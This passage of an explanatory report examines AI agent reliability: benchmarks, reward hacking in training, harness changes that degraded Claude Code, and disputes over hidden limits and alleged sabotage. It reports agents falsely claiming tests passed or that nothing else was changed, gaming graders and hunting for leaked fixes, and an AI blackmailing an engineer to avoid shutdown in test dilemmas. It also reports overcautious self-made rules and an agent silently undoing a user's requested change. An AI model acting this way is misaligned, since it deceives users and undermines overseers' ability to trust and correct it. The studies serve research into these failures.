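| GDPval | Quality compared with a professional's work | Parity (GPT-5.2) |
| Epoch's own tasks | Share of an employee's requirements met | About 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| HANDBOOK.md | Following a long company policy | 52.3% (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Remote Labor Index | Share of whole projects a client would accept | 4.17% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

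The models in the table come from different months, so it can't show whether agents are better at one kind of work than another. It does show that figures as far apart as 82% and 4% can both describe agents that do most of a job well but leave something for a person to fix.

Rankings also change between tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, but describes it as bad at software engineering. The same model was well behind Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. A company choosing a model would learn more from testing models on a few of its own recent tasks than from either ranking.

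All these tests end when the agent hands in its work. Running a business would test an agent differently, because mistakes such as setting a price too low or not paying a supplier would affect its later decisions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, mentions that Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business. Keeping a business profitable for months would show whether the agent notices and corrects its own bad decisions, in addition to the planning and building skills needed to start one.

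### How the errors compare with those in coding

Most of the errors that developers complain about also occur in research, analysis and office work. The agents in Owen and Bye's experiment misreported what they had achieved, GPT-6 Astra misdiagnosed a fault in its own setup, and the agents in Surge AI's test broke stated rules. The rebuilt economic website contained faulty code that ran without an error message.

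Poor selection doesn't clearly fit any of Tang and colleagues' seven forms of error. A report that omits its most important finding breaks no rule and may contain nothing false, and users can't object to the omission unless they already know what is missing. Epoch could detect such errors because its staff do the same work and know what a good result looks like. A manager who asks an agent for an analysis in an unfamiliar field lacks that knowledge.

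Checking also takes longer relative to doing the work. In the earlier example of 100 half-hour tasks, a person who spent ten minutes checking each one needed nearly 22 hours in total instead of 50. If checking each report against its sources takes 25 minutes, the total rises to almost 47 hours, so the agent saves only about three hours even though it succeeds at 90% of the tasks.

Users can check an agent's work more easily if they delegate parts of a task that can be checked separately. For example, a shop owner trying to explain a drop in October's orders could ask for a table of orders by day and device, compare a few rows with the shop's records, and then look for the cause. If the table showed that orders from phones stopped on October 12, the owner could notice this without relying on the agent to recognize its importance.

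## Why the errors persist in newer models

The web shop's owner can automatically check a shipping price but not a report on falling sales, and companies that train models have a similar problem. A program can reward a model for writing code that passes tests, but it can't easily reward the model for leaving the right file alone or admitting that a review is incomplete. Tang and colleagues suggested this as a reason broken constraints make up a growing share of developers' complaints, and experiments now support part of that explanation.

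### What training can reward

A model first learns from large amounts of text, then gets much of its skill as an agent from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behavior in its high-scoring attempts more likely. A typical coding task starts from a copy of a real project from just before somebody fixed a bug. The model gets a description of the bug and tries to fix it. A program then runs tests on the result and scores it 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

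Ideally, the scores used in training would be easy to produce in large numbers, match what the user wants and be hard to game. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) argues that no current method does all three. Tests are easy to run at scale and fairly hard to game, but they cover "only a thin layer of intent". A model acting as a judge can take more of the user's wishes into account, but the model in training learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses. For example, when judges scored web pages from code and screenshots, models learned to write longer and longer code. Human experts are accurate and hard to fool, but they can't review the huge number of attempts that training requires.

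Suppose a training task based on the web shop tests only the shipping price. An agent that fixes the price gets the full score even if it also rewrites the banner, ignores the formatting rules and reports checks it never ran. Someone could add a test that the banner stays the same, but they would have to foresee that change, and in another task changing the banner might be right.

The tests can also be wrong. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose instructions referred to private discussions, and tests that expected a typo in the output. A model that does such a task correctly gets no reward.

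A shortcut can spread during training even if the model rarely uses it at first. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 5% of its attempts. The shortcut passes the tests 80% of the time, and honest work passes 60% of the time. If each round of training teaches the model to reproduce its mix of passing attempts, it will take the shortcut in 6.6% of attempts after one round and 48% after ten.

### Models that look for the answer

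Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. Several developers have reported it in their own training. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved the official fix from a project's version history or copied working code from another folder. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that downloaded the latest version of the software it was supposed to repair. Its developers now use a separate "hack agent" to search training tasks for leaks before the model is trained on them.

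The Qwen Team found that its model took such a shortcut, retrieving an existing solution, in only 4.32% of training attempts, but 72.34% of those attempts passed, compared with about 60% overall. The team then added a monitor that read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behavior. The table shows the average results on three coding benchmarks.

| | Without monitor | With monitor |
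|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitor greatly reduced shortcuts, but the total pass rate fell, so a company that looked only at total passes would have chosen the worse model. The improvement may also be smaller than it appears, because the benchmark results depend on a monitor too, and any shortcut it missed would count as honest work.

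Models also look for answers in places where there are none. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 repair tasks from large projects such as the Linux kernel, after removing later versions of the code and blocking the internet. Nearly every model tried to find the existing fix anyway. On a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the project's stored history. It searched the history, tried to reach the internet and looked through the rest of the disk before planning its own repair. Models made such attempts mostly on hard tasks, and none did so when asked to correct an email address.

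Some of this behavior would be sensible in ordinary work, where most users would want the agent to find a fix that a project's maintainers had already made. Searching the whole disk is harder to defend, because on a developer's computer it could reach other projects and passwords. Claude Opus 4.8 had only one flagged action, a search of installed packages while repairing a build system, which Gui considers ordinary engineering.

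### Evidence that training causes reward hacking

Gui believes that models learned to look for answers from training tasks that leaked them, but the experiment didn't test this. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to testing it by comparing four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning. The paper uses eight situations in which a model could score well by doing something its user would not want. In one, the model had to summarize a file that was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was tested separately, read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and invented a summary.

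The later model in each pair exploited such flaws 32% to 170% more often. The rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding situations and 43% in the others, as one would expect if models had learned the behavior mainly from coding tasks. But some of the earlier models were too weak to get far enough to cheat, so these increases exaggerate how much training changed models' willingness to cheat. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to exploit a particular flaw, reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it.

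There is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can make models game a score, but it is still a conjecture that the same training causes most of the broken constraints, overreach and false reports in ordinary work. An invented summary is much like a false report of finished work, but deleting a user's file while tidying a folder doesn't obviously earn a reward in training. Vague instructions and lost context can produce many of the same errors even if training doesn't reward them. A direct test would compare two versions of a model that differ only in how training rewarded restraint.

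Companies see related problems in recent models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. These terms describe the behavior but don't explain how the models acquired it.

### When good behavior does not carry over

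Companies can also train good behavior directly, but a model that behaves well in the training situations may not behave well in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this using fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, on different sets of examples.

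| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehavior in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, AI also gives ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations close to the test. The model trained on advice also behaved best in a broader audit, while training on near-copies of the test improved the test result but not behavior in audits of other situations. The explanations in the examples were essential. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehavior rose to 19%.

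The original misbehavior probably arose because Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. On this explanation, a model acting as an agent was in an unfamiliar situation and fell back on patterns from its initial training text, including stories about dangerous AIs. Two results support this. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in test dilemmas when the AI had a name other than Claude. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also improved behavior, even though the tools were of no use there.

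If the same is true of everyday errors, training a model not to delete failing tests might not stop it from loosening them, or from dropping awkward figures from a sales report. But blackmail is very different from ignoring a formatting rule, so the experiments don't show how much this problem contributes to ordinary mistakes. Kutasov and colleagues also don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to game rewards if its training tasks encouraged it.

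A more recent experiment had broader success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

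Anthropic points out that the experiment didn't test whether the improvements survive a lot of further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how models become better agents. In Kutasov and colleagues' work, the improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behavior. Training that rewards only passing tests could have a different effect.

Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now tries to trace unwanted behavior to its causes, partly by examining the model's internal activity. Such examination is becoming more necessary because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning.

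### Why correcting an agent does not teach it

Correcting an agent does not change its model, so an agent that is told about a new shipping policy in one session may make the same wrong guess about it in the next. The correction carries over only if it is in a file that the new session reads, such as a rules file or a memory file, which holds notes that the agent or the harness saves for later sessions.

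Corrections can reach a later model if its developer trains on them. The Qwen Team collected more than 125,000 records of the company's engineers working with a coding assistant. The team used a model to classify each of the engineers' replies after the initial request, and found that 20.0% were negative and 3.5% positive. The rest were neutral, since satisfied people tend to move on to the next request. Training a new version of the model on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one of them.

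### Whether rules files improve results

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested rules files on two sets of coding tasks, one with files written by a model and one with files developers wrote for their own projects. Neither kind generally raised the success rate, and the files increased the cost of running the agent by more than 20% on average. Agents mostly followed the instructions in the files. Project overviews, which AI companies recommend including, did not help.

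A second controlled test, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), used two agents on projects whose rules files the researchers had rated good or excellent. It covered only 17 tasks, too few to reliably detect a small effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses both tests and argues that narrow rules against specific failures may still be worth having, because agents followed instructions even when overall success didn't improve.

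This conclusion is reasonable, because the tests measured success by whether the code worked, and many of users' rules cover things that such tests don't check. For example, a rule against editing the basket page could prevent a serious error without making any more tests pass.

Such a rule can also save more than it costs. Suppose a run costs $2 and the rules file adds 40 cents. If a rule prevents an error that would take $15 of a developer's time to repair, the file recovers its cost by preventing one such error in every 37 runs. A long project description would have to save a similar amount, and Gloaguen's results suggest that it usually doesn't.

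Neither test covered memory files that an agent updates as it works. Such files could preserve useful corrections, but they could also carry a wrong explanation into every later session.

### Meiklejohn's 52 guardrails

In *Babysitting the Agent*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes adding 52 guardrails in two weeks while building a social app for live music. Many were hooks or other automatic checks rather than written rules, and each responded to a specific error. For example, after the agent claimed that tests had passed when the only recent run was from a different version of the code, Meiklejohn added a hook that blocked uploads unless the tests had run since the latest change.

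Each hook worked against the error it was designed for, but new kinds of error kept appearing. The agent redesigned the app's festival pages, reported 543 passing tests and took screenshots that looked fine. On the live site, the main image was a black rectangle and visitors couldn't click on the event cards. Repairing the redesign took five more rounds of changes.

In Meiklejohn's log of notable failures, false claims that something worked made up 11 of 22 entries in the first week and 16 of 34 in the second. The share stayed close to half across four configurations of Claude models. These figures don't show that the guardrails failed, because the log doesn't include how many errors they prevented or how much more work the agent did in the second week. But they fit Meiklejohn's complaint that somebody still had to open every finished page and click through it. A hook can require a test run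 or a screenshot, but it can't easily check whether the page is what the user wanted.

### Whether more capable models will be reliable

People who expect better models to solve these problems can point to progress. Developers object less often per message than they did in early 2025, and agents can finish much longer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's behavior in Gui's experiment also shows that a capable model does not necessarily go looking for the answer when a task is hard.

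Skeptics reply that reliability has improved less than ability, as it did between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 in Rabanser and colleagues' tests on web research. Consistency changed little partly because the two models' success rates, 33% and 63%, are about equally far from 50%, where outcomes are hardest to predict. It may not rise much until accuracy is higher. The distance from 50% doesn't explain why GPT-5.5's confidence was a slightly worse guide to which answers were right.

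Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, argues that people underestimate how much improvement is still necessary, because going from 90% to 99% reliability sounds like a small step but means cutting errors from ten in a hundred to one. Gorman, who trains software developers, compares this with software that must almost never fail, where going from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90% was, and going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. Beyond some point, preventing another error costs more than it saves, so Gorman expects people to stay involved in the work.

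The argument is an analogy and uses no data from agents. METR's time horizons suggest that a tenfold cut in errors may not take long. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in about a year. If the hazard rate is constant during a task, agents would then succeed about 99% of the time on a task they now complete 90% of the time. If the hazard rate falls as a task goes on, as it typically does for agents (k = 0.6), the success rate would reach about 97% in a year and 99% after about 20 months.

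Gorman's best reply is that this forecast depends on tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can score. Those tasks are also the easiest to reward in training. Progress on them may be weak evidence of whether an agent asks before changing a live system or admits that it skipped part of a review.

Better checking could also make up for a less reliable model by catching errors before they spread. Gorman accepts this possibility but doubts that good enough checks would take little work. They may for code with a thorough test suite, but much office work still needs a person to check it.

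In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 programs, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together. Nearly all the agents passed almost all the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, but none closed the gap. Among the worst results, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

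Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but only some of it clearly was. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized answers to the visible tests. But an agent that didn't cheat could also fail the hidden tests because it couldn't make the parts of a large program work together. More capable models should fail this way less often, while how often they cheat also depends on what training rewards.

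### Harder work for better agents

As agents improve, people give them larger and harder tasks, so users may see as many failures as before. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of five hours and its user gives it half-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, it succeeds 93% of the time. A year later, the user gives one-hour tasks to an agent with a ten-hour horizon, which has the same success rate. About one task in 15 still fails, and each failure now affects twice as much work.

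A user in this position could fairly complain that the agent is no more dependable than before, even though it would now do last year's tasks better. The user may also have more trouble finding the errors. Zhao and colleagues note that agents now produce more code than developers can review, which leaves automated tests as the main check. On the largest programs in their study, those tests provided the least evidence of whether the software worked.

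## When the product around the model changes

An agent can also get worse from one week to the next while the model's weights and the user's tasks stay the same, because the company behind it keeps changing the software around the model. The model name the user sees usually stays the same too.

### What can change under the same name

| What changes | What it does | What users may notice |
|---|---|---|
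| Served version | Determines which weights a model name refers to | Different answers and habits |
| Inference software | Runs the calculations and picks each token | Stray characters, odd mistakes |
| Default reasoning effort | Sets how much the model reasons before acting | Faster but shallower work |
| System prompt | Gives the model the company's own instructions | Shorter, longer or less careful work |
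| Context handling | Selects the text the model receives at each step | Forgetting and repetition |
| Routing | Picks the server that handles a request | Trouble for some users only |

The first row covers model names that a company can switch to a new version without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through such a name, two months apart. The balance between harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations reversed between the two tests.

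Harnesses change much more often. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists more than 130 versions between April 20 and September 18, 2026, or almost one a day. Even a welcome update can change how an agent behaves. The September 18 version started reading AGENTS.md in projects without a CLAUDE.md file, so some agents received rules that earlier versions had not loaded.

### A lower default effort

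In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The changes did not affect developers who called the model directly from their own programs.

The first change was deliberate. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because, at high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and it used up subscribers' limits faster. Anthropic explained the change in the product and let users switch back, but most kept the new default. Many then reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7, after users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

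Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort did slightly worse and was much faster on most tasks, and the company considered this a good trade. But a small average loss can be a large one for some users. For example, if success falls from 60% to 40% on the hardest 10% of tasks and stays the same on the rest, the average falls by only two percentage points, but a user who mostly brings hard problems to the agent sees a drop of nearly 20.

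### Reasoning deleted on every turn

The second change was meant to save time and money when a user returned to an old session. Anthropic's servers discard their saved calculations for a session after a period of inactivity, so they have to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. On March 26, Anthropic began removing old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour, which left less text to process.

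The agent's earlier reasoning should have been cleared once, when the user came back. Because of a bug, it was cleared on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the agent lost even the reasoning behind its current action.

Suppose the web shop's owner takes a long lunch after the agent has read the version history and corrected the shipping test. When work resumes, the agent's context still contains the commands, their output and the edit, but it soon loses the reasoning that connected them. The agent may read the same files again, or mistake its own edit for an error and undo it. Users of Claude Code reported this forgetfulness and repetition, as well as odd choices of tools. Deleting the reasoning also made the saved calculations useless, so the servers had to redo them. Anthropic believes this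 is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10. Anthropic later asked Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 to review the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the code of related projects, but Opus 4.6 did not.

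### A limit on length

The third change came with the release of Opus 4.7 on April 16. This model writes more than its predecessor, which helps with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail.

Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing individual lines from the prompt to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20.

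The drop likely occurred because a model's remarks between tool calls become part of its context. An agent limited to 25 words when describing a failed test may leave out a detail it needs a few steps later. Few users could have noticed a decline of this size on their own. If success fell by three percentage points, a user who gave the agent ten tasks a day would have seen about one extra failure in the four days.

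### Why the decline looked random

The three changes started and ended on different dates and affected different users. The table shows what four people using Opus 4.6 would have experienced, assuming each fix reached them immediately.

| User | March 4–25 | March 26–April 6 | April 7–9 | April 10–15 | April 16–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort, no long breaks | Low effort | Low effort | Normal | Normal | Length limit |
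| Default effort, long breaks | Low effort | Low effort, lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Length limit |
| High effort, no long breaks | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Length limit |
| High effort, long breaks | Normal | Lost reasoning | Lost reasoning | Normal | Length limit |

In early April, the second user could have had a bad week while the third noticed nothing unusual. The third user's agent also failed sometimes because of ordinary variation between runs, which made the pattern even harder to see. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

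Anthropic promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, to have more employees use the public version of Claude Code, and to introduce risky changes gradually. Gradual release is probably the most useful of these, because it lets the company compare users who have a change with users who don't. Wider staff use of the public version might not have exposed the bug that deleted reasoning, because the display change hid it even when staff tested public builds.

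### The inference faults of 2025

Anthropic had dealt with a similar wave of complaints the year before, when the faults were in routing and inference. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers configured for a much longer context window, at first 0.8% of them. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

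Some users had far more trouble than others because the routing was "sticky", meaning that after one request reached a wrong server, later ones usually went there too. Suppose each session has 100 requests and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. If every request had the same independent chance of being misrouted, 55% of sessions would contain at least one bad response, and usually only one or two. If routing were completely sticky, 0.8% of sessions would get bad responses throughout and the rest would get none. The overall error rate is the same, but in the second case a few users would reasonably report that the product is broken, while almost everyone else would see no problem.

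The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The third fault affected how the software picked the next token. Anthropic's models run across many chips, which must identify the same tokens as most probable. Some calculations kept more digits than others, so the chips could rank different tokens first, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable one. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August it replaced the workaround with what it believed was a proper repair, which exposed a different bug the workaround had hidden. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens now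 occasionally picked entirely wrong ones, though only with some batch sizes and model setups. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic confirmed this fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody connected them with that day's routing change. Anthropic then promised more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live service. These may have helped the company immediately rule out an inference fault in 2026, but the problem that time was in the harness.

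### OpenAI's search for a cause

Users complained about Codex around the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's Codex team found no single large cause. Engineers put all employees on the same setup as customers, removed more than 60 switches that controlled optional features, and examined over 100 reported problems a day.

OpenAI found several small causes for the decline in Codex's performance. Some older hardware did slightly worse in tests, so OpenAI stopped using it. More sessions were running long enough for the harness to replace the conversation with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users had also connected more outside tools to their agents, and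 simpler setups did better in OpenAI's evaluations. Part of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex.

This investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* traced it to a security measure in a version of the command-line program released on October 1, 2025. In some setups, programs that Codex started did not receive the same environment variables (settings such as where to find other software) as programs the user started by hand. The programs Codex started then fell back to other behavior without an error message. The fault appeared only in released versions and only on some computers, so it was easy to dismiss as a vague feeling that Codex was slow. Fitch reported the cause on January 8, 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI published its findings, and a fix followed the next day.

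### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Even before these products existed, people suspected that models had secretly become worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* and found large changes on several tasks. In one test, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Critics objected that this partly measured formatting. The June version put marks around its code to display it neatly in a chat window, but the code won't run if the marks are left in. The test also checked only whether a program ran, not whether it solved the problem. The criticism is right about ability, since formatting code for readers does not make a model worse at programming. But software that ran GPT-4's answers automatically would still have broken in June.

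Chen, Zaharia and Zou also measured how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again, and got rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A small difference between March and June could therefore appear even if nothing had changed. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same questions daily and monthly, which makes it easier to see when a change happened.

### Hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

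The clearest confirmed case of deliberate downgrading came in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic disclosed in the model's 319-page system card that it would give weaker help with some work on advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Users would get a worse answer without notice, as Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. For requests about biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic openly switched users to a less powerful model. The hidden methods included changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of it. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

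Researchers and developers protested within hours. Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible, so a flagged request now goes to Opus 4.8 and the user sees the switch. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that it hid the limits at first because hidden safeguards were ready sooner and could target fewer requests. Visible ones take longer to build, the company said, because people can probe them for weaknesses.

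Less than seven weeks before this release, Anthropic wrote in its April report, "We never intentionally degrade our models". The hidden limits were narrow, and the company disclosed them, but users can no longer take that sentence literally. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026), a developer who trains small models for a travel app explains that if Claude gives bad advice about such a model, the developer can't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem has no solution, or a hidden limit applied.

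### The accusations of November 2026

In late November, users again accused Claude of sabotaging machine learning work. According to Pearl's *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (2026), the developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models tried to sabotage such research at every stage. Another developer, Astropulse, compared a model whose training Claude had managed for 24,000 steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) reports that Astropulse also had Gemini inspect other projects, where it found "active decisions" to slow down the developer's tools.

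Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work, and said it doesn't weaken answers about AI research when the model is in use. Arbus attributed some of the reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during a long task. But Arbus also said Anthropic had used training to limit some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills, such as writing kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips.

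The evidence for these accusations is weak. Two training runs by different agents can differ for many reasons, and a second model that reviews slow code can identify a bad choice but not the motive behind it. Schirano's report that Claude would "admit" a mistake adds little, because a model asked to explain itself often agrees with the user. Still, a kernel developer may be right that Fable 5.2 is worse at writing kernels than its other abilities would suggest, and that Anthropic intended this.

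Overcaution can also look a lot like sabotage. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating service, wanted Claude to build filters for race and IQ. In the records Kozloski published, the agent apparently agreed to add a policy on race, later removed it and did not report the removal. If that account is accurate, the agent overrode its user and hid it, which is a serious error whether or not Anthropic was involved.

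### What evidence would settle the question

Many users also suspect that companies quietly serve a weaker model when demand is high. Anthropic denied this outright in 2025, and none of the confirmed faults was a secret measure like this. But users who noticed worse answers at busy times in August 2025 may have been right about the pattern, because one fault grew after Anthropic changed how it balanced its load, and another appeared only at certain batch sizes, which depend on traffic. The lower default effort of March 2026 is closer to what users suspect, because Anthropic knowingly gave most users less reasoning per task, partly to make their usage limits last longer, although it announced the change.

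The companies have an obvious interest in denying deliberate downgrading, since serving weaker answers would save them money. Their reports are fairly credible about the faults they describe, because they include embarrassing details that outsiders could not have discovered. But readers can't tell from the reports whether the companies left anything out.

An outside group could test the claim about demand by sending the same tasks at busy and quiet hours for several weeks, with the same model version, effort and prompt. If the results were equally good, any downgrading would be too small for the test to detect. If they were worse at busy hours, that would confirm the pattern but not the motive, since a bug could produce the same result. To establish the motive, an auditor would need the company's internal records of what it changed and why.

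A test for hidden limits on AI research could pair tasks that need nearly the same code but have different stated purposes, such as training a language model and training a weather model. Graders would score the work without knowing its purpose. If Anthropic had limited the underlying skill in training, the agent should score poorly on both tasks, while a limit on certain topics should lower only the language model score. The agent's own caution could also lower only that score, so researchers would have to check its notes and reasoning for rules it had made up.

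Status pages are a poor substitute for such tests. On November 27, in the middle of the sabotage dispute, Anthropic posted a notice titled *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), but it concerned requests that failed with an error, not worse answers. Companies could help more by attaching to each response a record of the exact model version, reasoning effort, system prompt version and server type. OpenAI built part of this for its own engineers during the Codex investigation by linking users' feedback to the hardware that had handled the conversation.

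## How users collect evidence from their own sessions

Companies don't yet attach such a record to their responses, so users who suspect a decline have to collect their own evidence. Most of it is already on their computers, though some disappears within weeks.

### What a session leaves behind

Claude Code saves every session to a file on the user's computer, with one line for each event. These files are easy to misread. Rhizome Lab's *Claude Code Session Log Analysis* describes a session with a 59-megabyte main file and more than 15 smaller files for helper agents that the main agent had started. A search of the main file alone would miss the helpers' work. The log has 3,918 entries labeled "user", but nearly all of these are probably tool results, since the log also has 3,853 tool calls. The person may have typed only about 65 of the "user" entries.

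The project's version history shows which files changed, whatever the agent reported, and lets the user restore the starting point for another run. Hooks can log events as they happen, such as each time the agent tries to stop. The user's corrections and interruptions show what the user objected to at the time.

Each of these sources has gaps. In its advice on using hooks to approve actions, Anthropic warns that older versions of Claude Code leave no record when a hook managed by the user's company refuses a direct tool call. An empty log therefore doesn't prove that nothing happened. Claude Code also deletes old transcripts unless the user changes a setting. In Hacker News' *Issue*, a long discussion among programmers about Claude Code's decline, one user advises keeping transcripts for a year, because people without old logs must rely on memory.

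### From a complaint to a record

A useful record describes one event in enough detail for someone else to find it in the transcript and try to reproduce it. Nobody can check a general complaint such as "Claude was lazy this week", even if it is true.

It helps to save the transcript and note the current commit before replying to the agent. The reply will probably contain a complaint about the error, and agents often agree with whatever the user suggests, so their later explanations are poor evidence. The user can search the tool calls for the first wrong action, which may come long before the visible damage, and compare it with something the agent did not write, such as the version history. Running the task again from the saved commit shows whether the error recurs.

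The table is an invented record from the web shop, with invented product names.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | November 10, 2026, 14:05 to 14:32 |
| Versions | ExampleCoder 4.2.1; model example-large-2026-10-01; rules file of November 3 |
| Settings | High reasoning effort; edits allowed without approval; no outside tools |
| Starting point | Commit 7c1e0b2; 211 tests pass, one fails |
| Instructions | Request: "The shipping test is failing. Please fix it." Rules file: "Ask before editing the basket page." |
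| Action | Corrected the test, then changed the banner on the basket page without asking |
| Agent's report | "I fixed the shipping test and changed nothing else." |
| Evidence | Tool call 31 in the transcript; version history shows two changed files |
| Context | Rules file loaded at the start; no summary of the conversation yet |
| Cost | 12 minutes to find and undo; the page never went live |
| Recurrence | Five more runs from the same commit: edited the page in two, hid the edit in one |
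| Opportunities | The rule applied in 11 sessions that week; no other violation found |
| Cause | Unknown |

The record describes the agent's actions and leaves out words such as "lazy", which would explain them. It also includes the number of sessions in which the rule could have failed. Without that number, the user can't tell whether the list of errors grew only because they gave the agent more work.

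With the version number, the user can check the harness's release notes for changes that might explain the error. For example, Anthropic changed Claude Code on November 6 so that some calls to outside tools move to the background right away. If an agent started reporting results before such calls had finished, and first did so that day, the user could test whether this change was the cause.

### Laurenzo's 6,852 sessions

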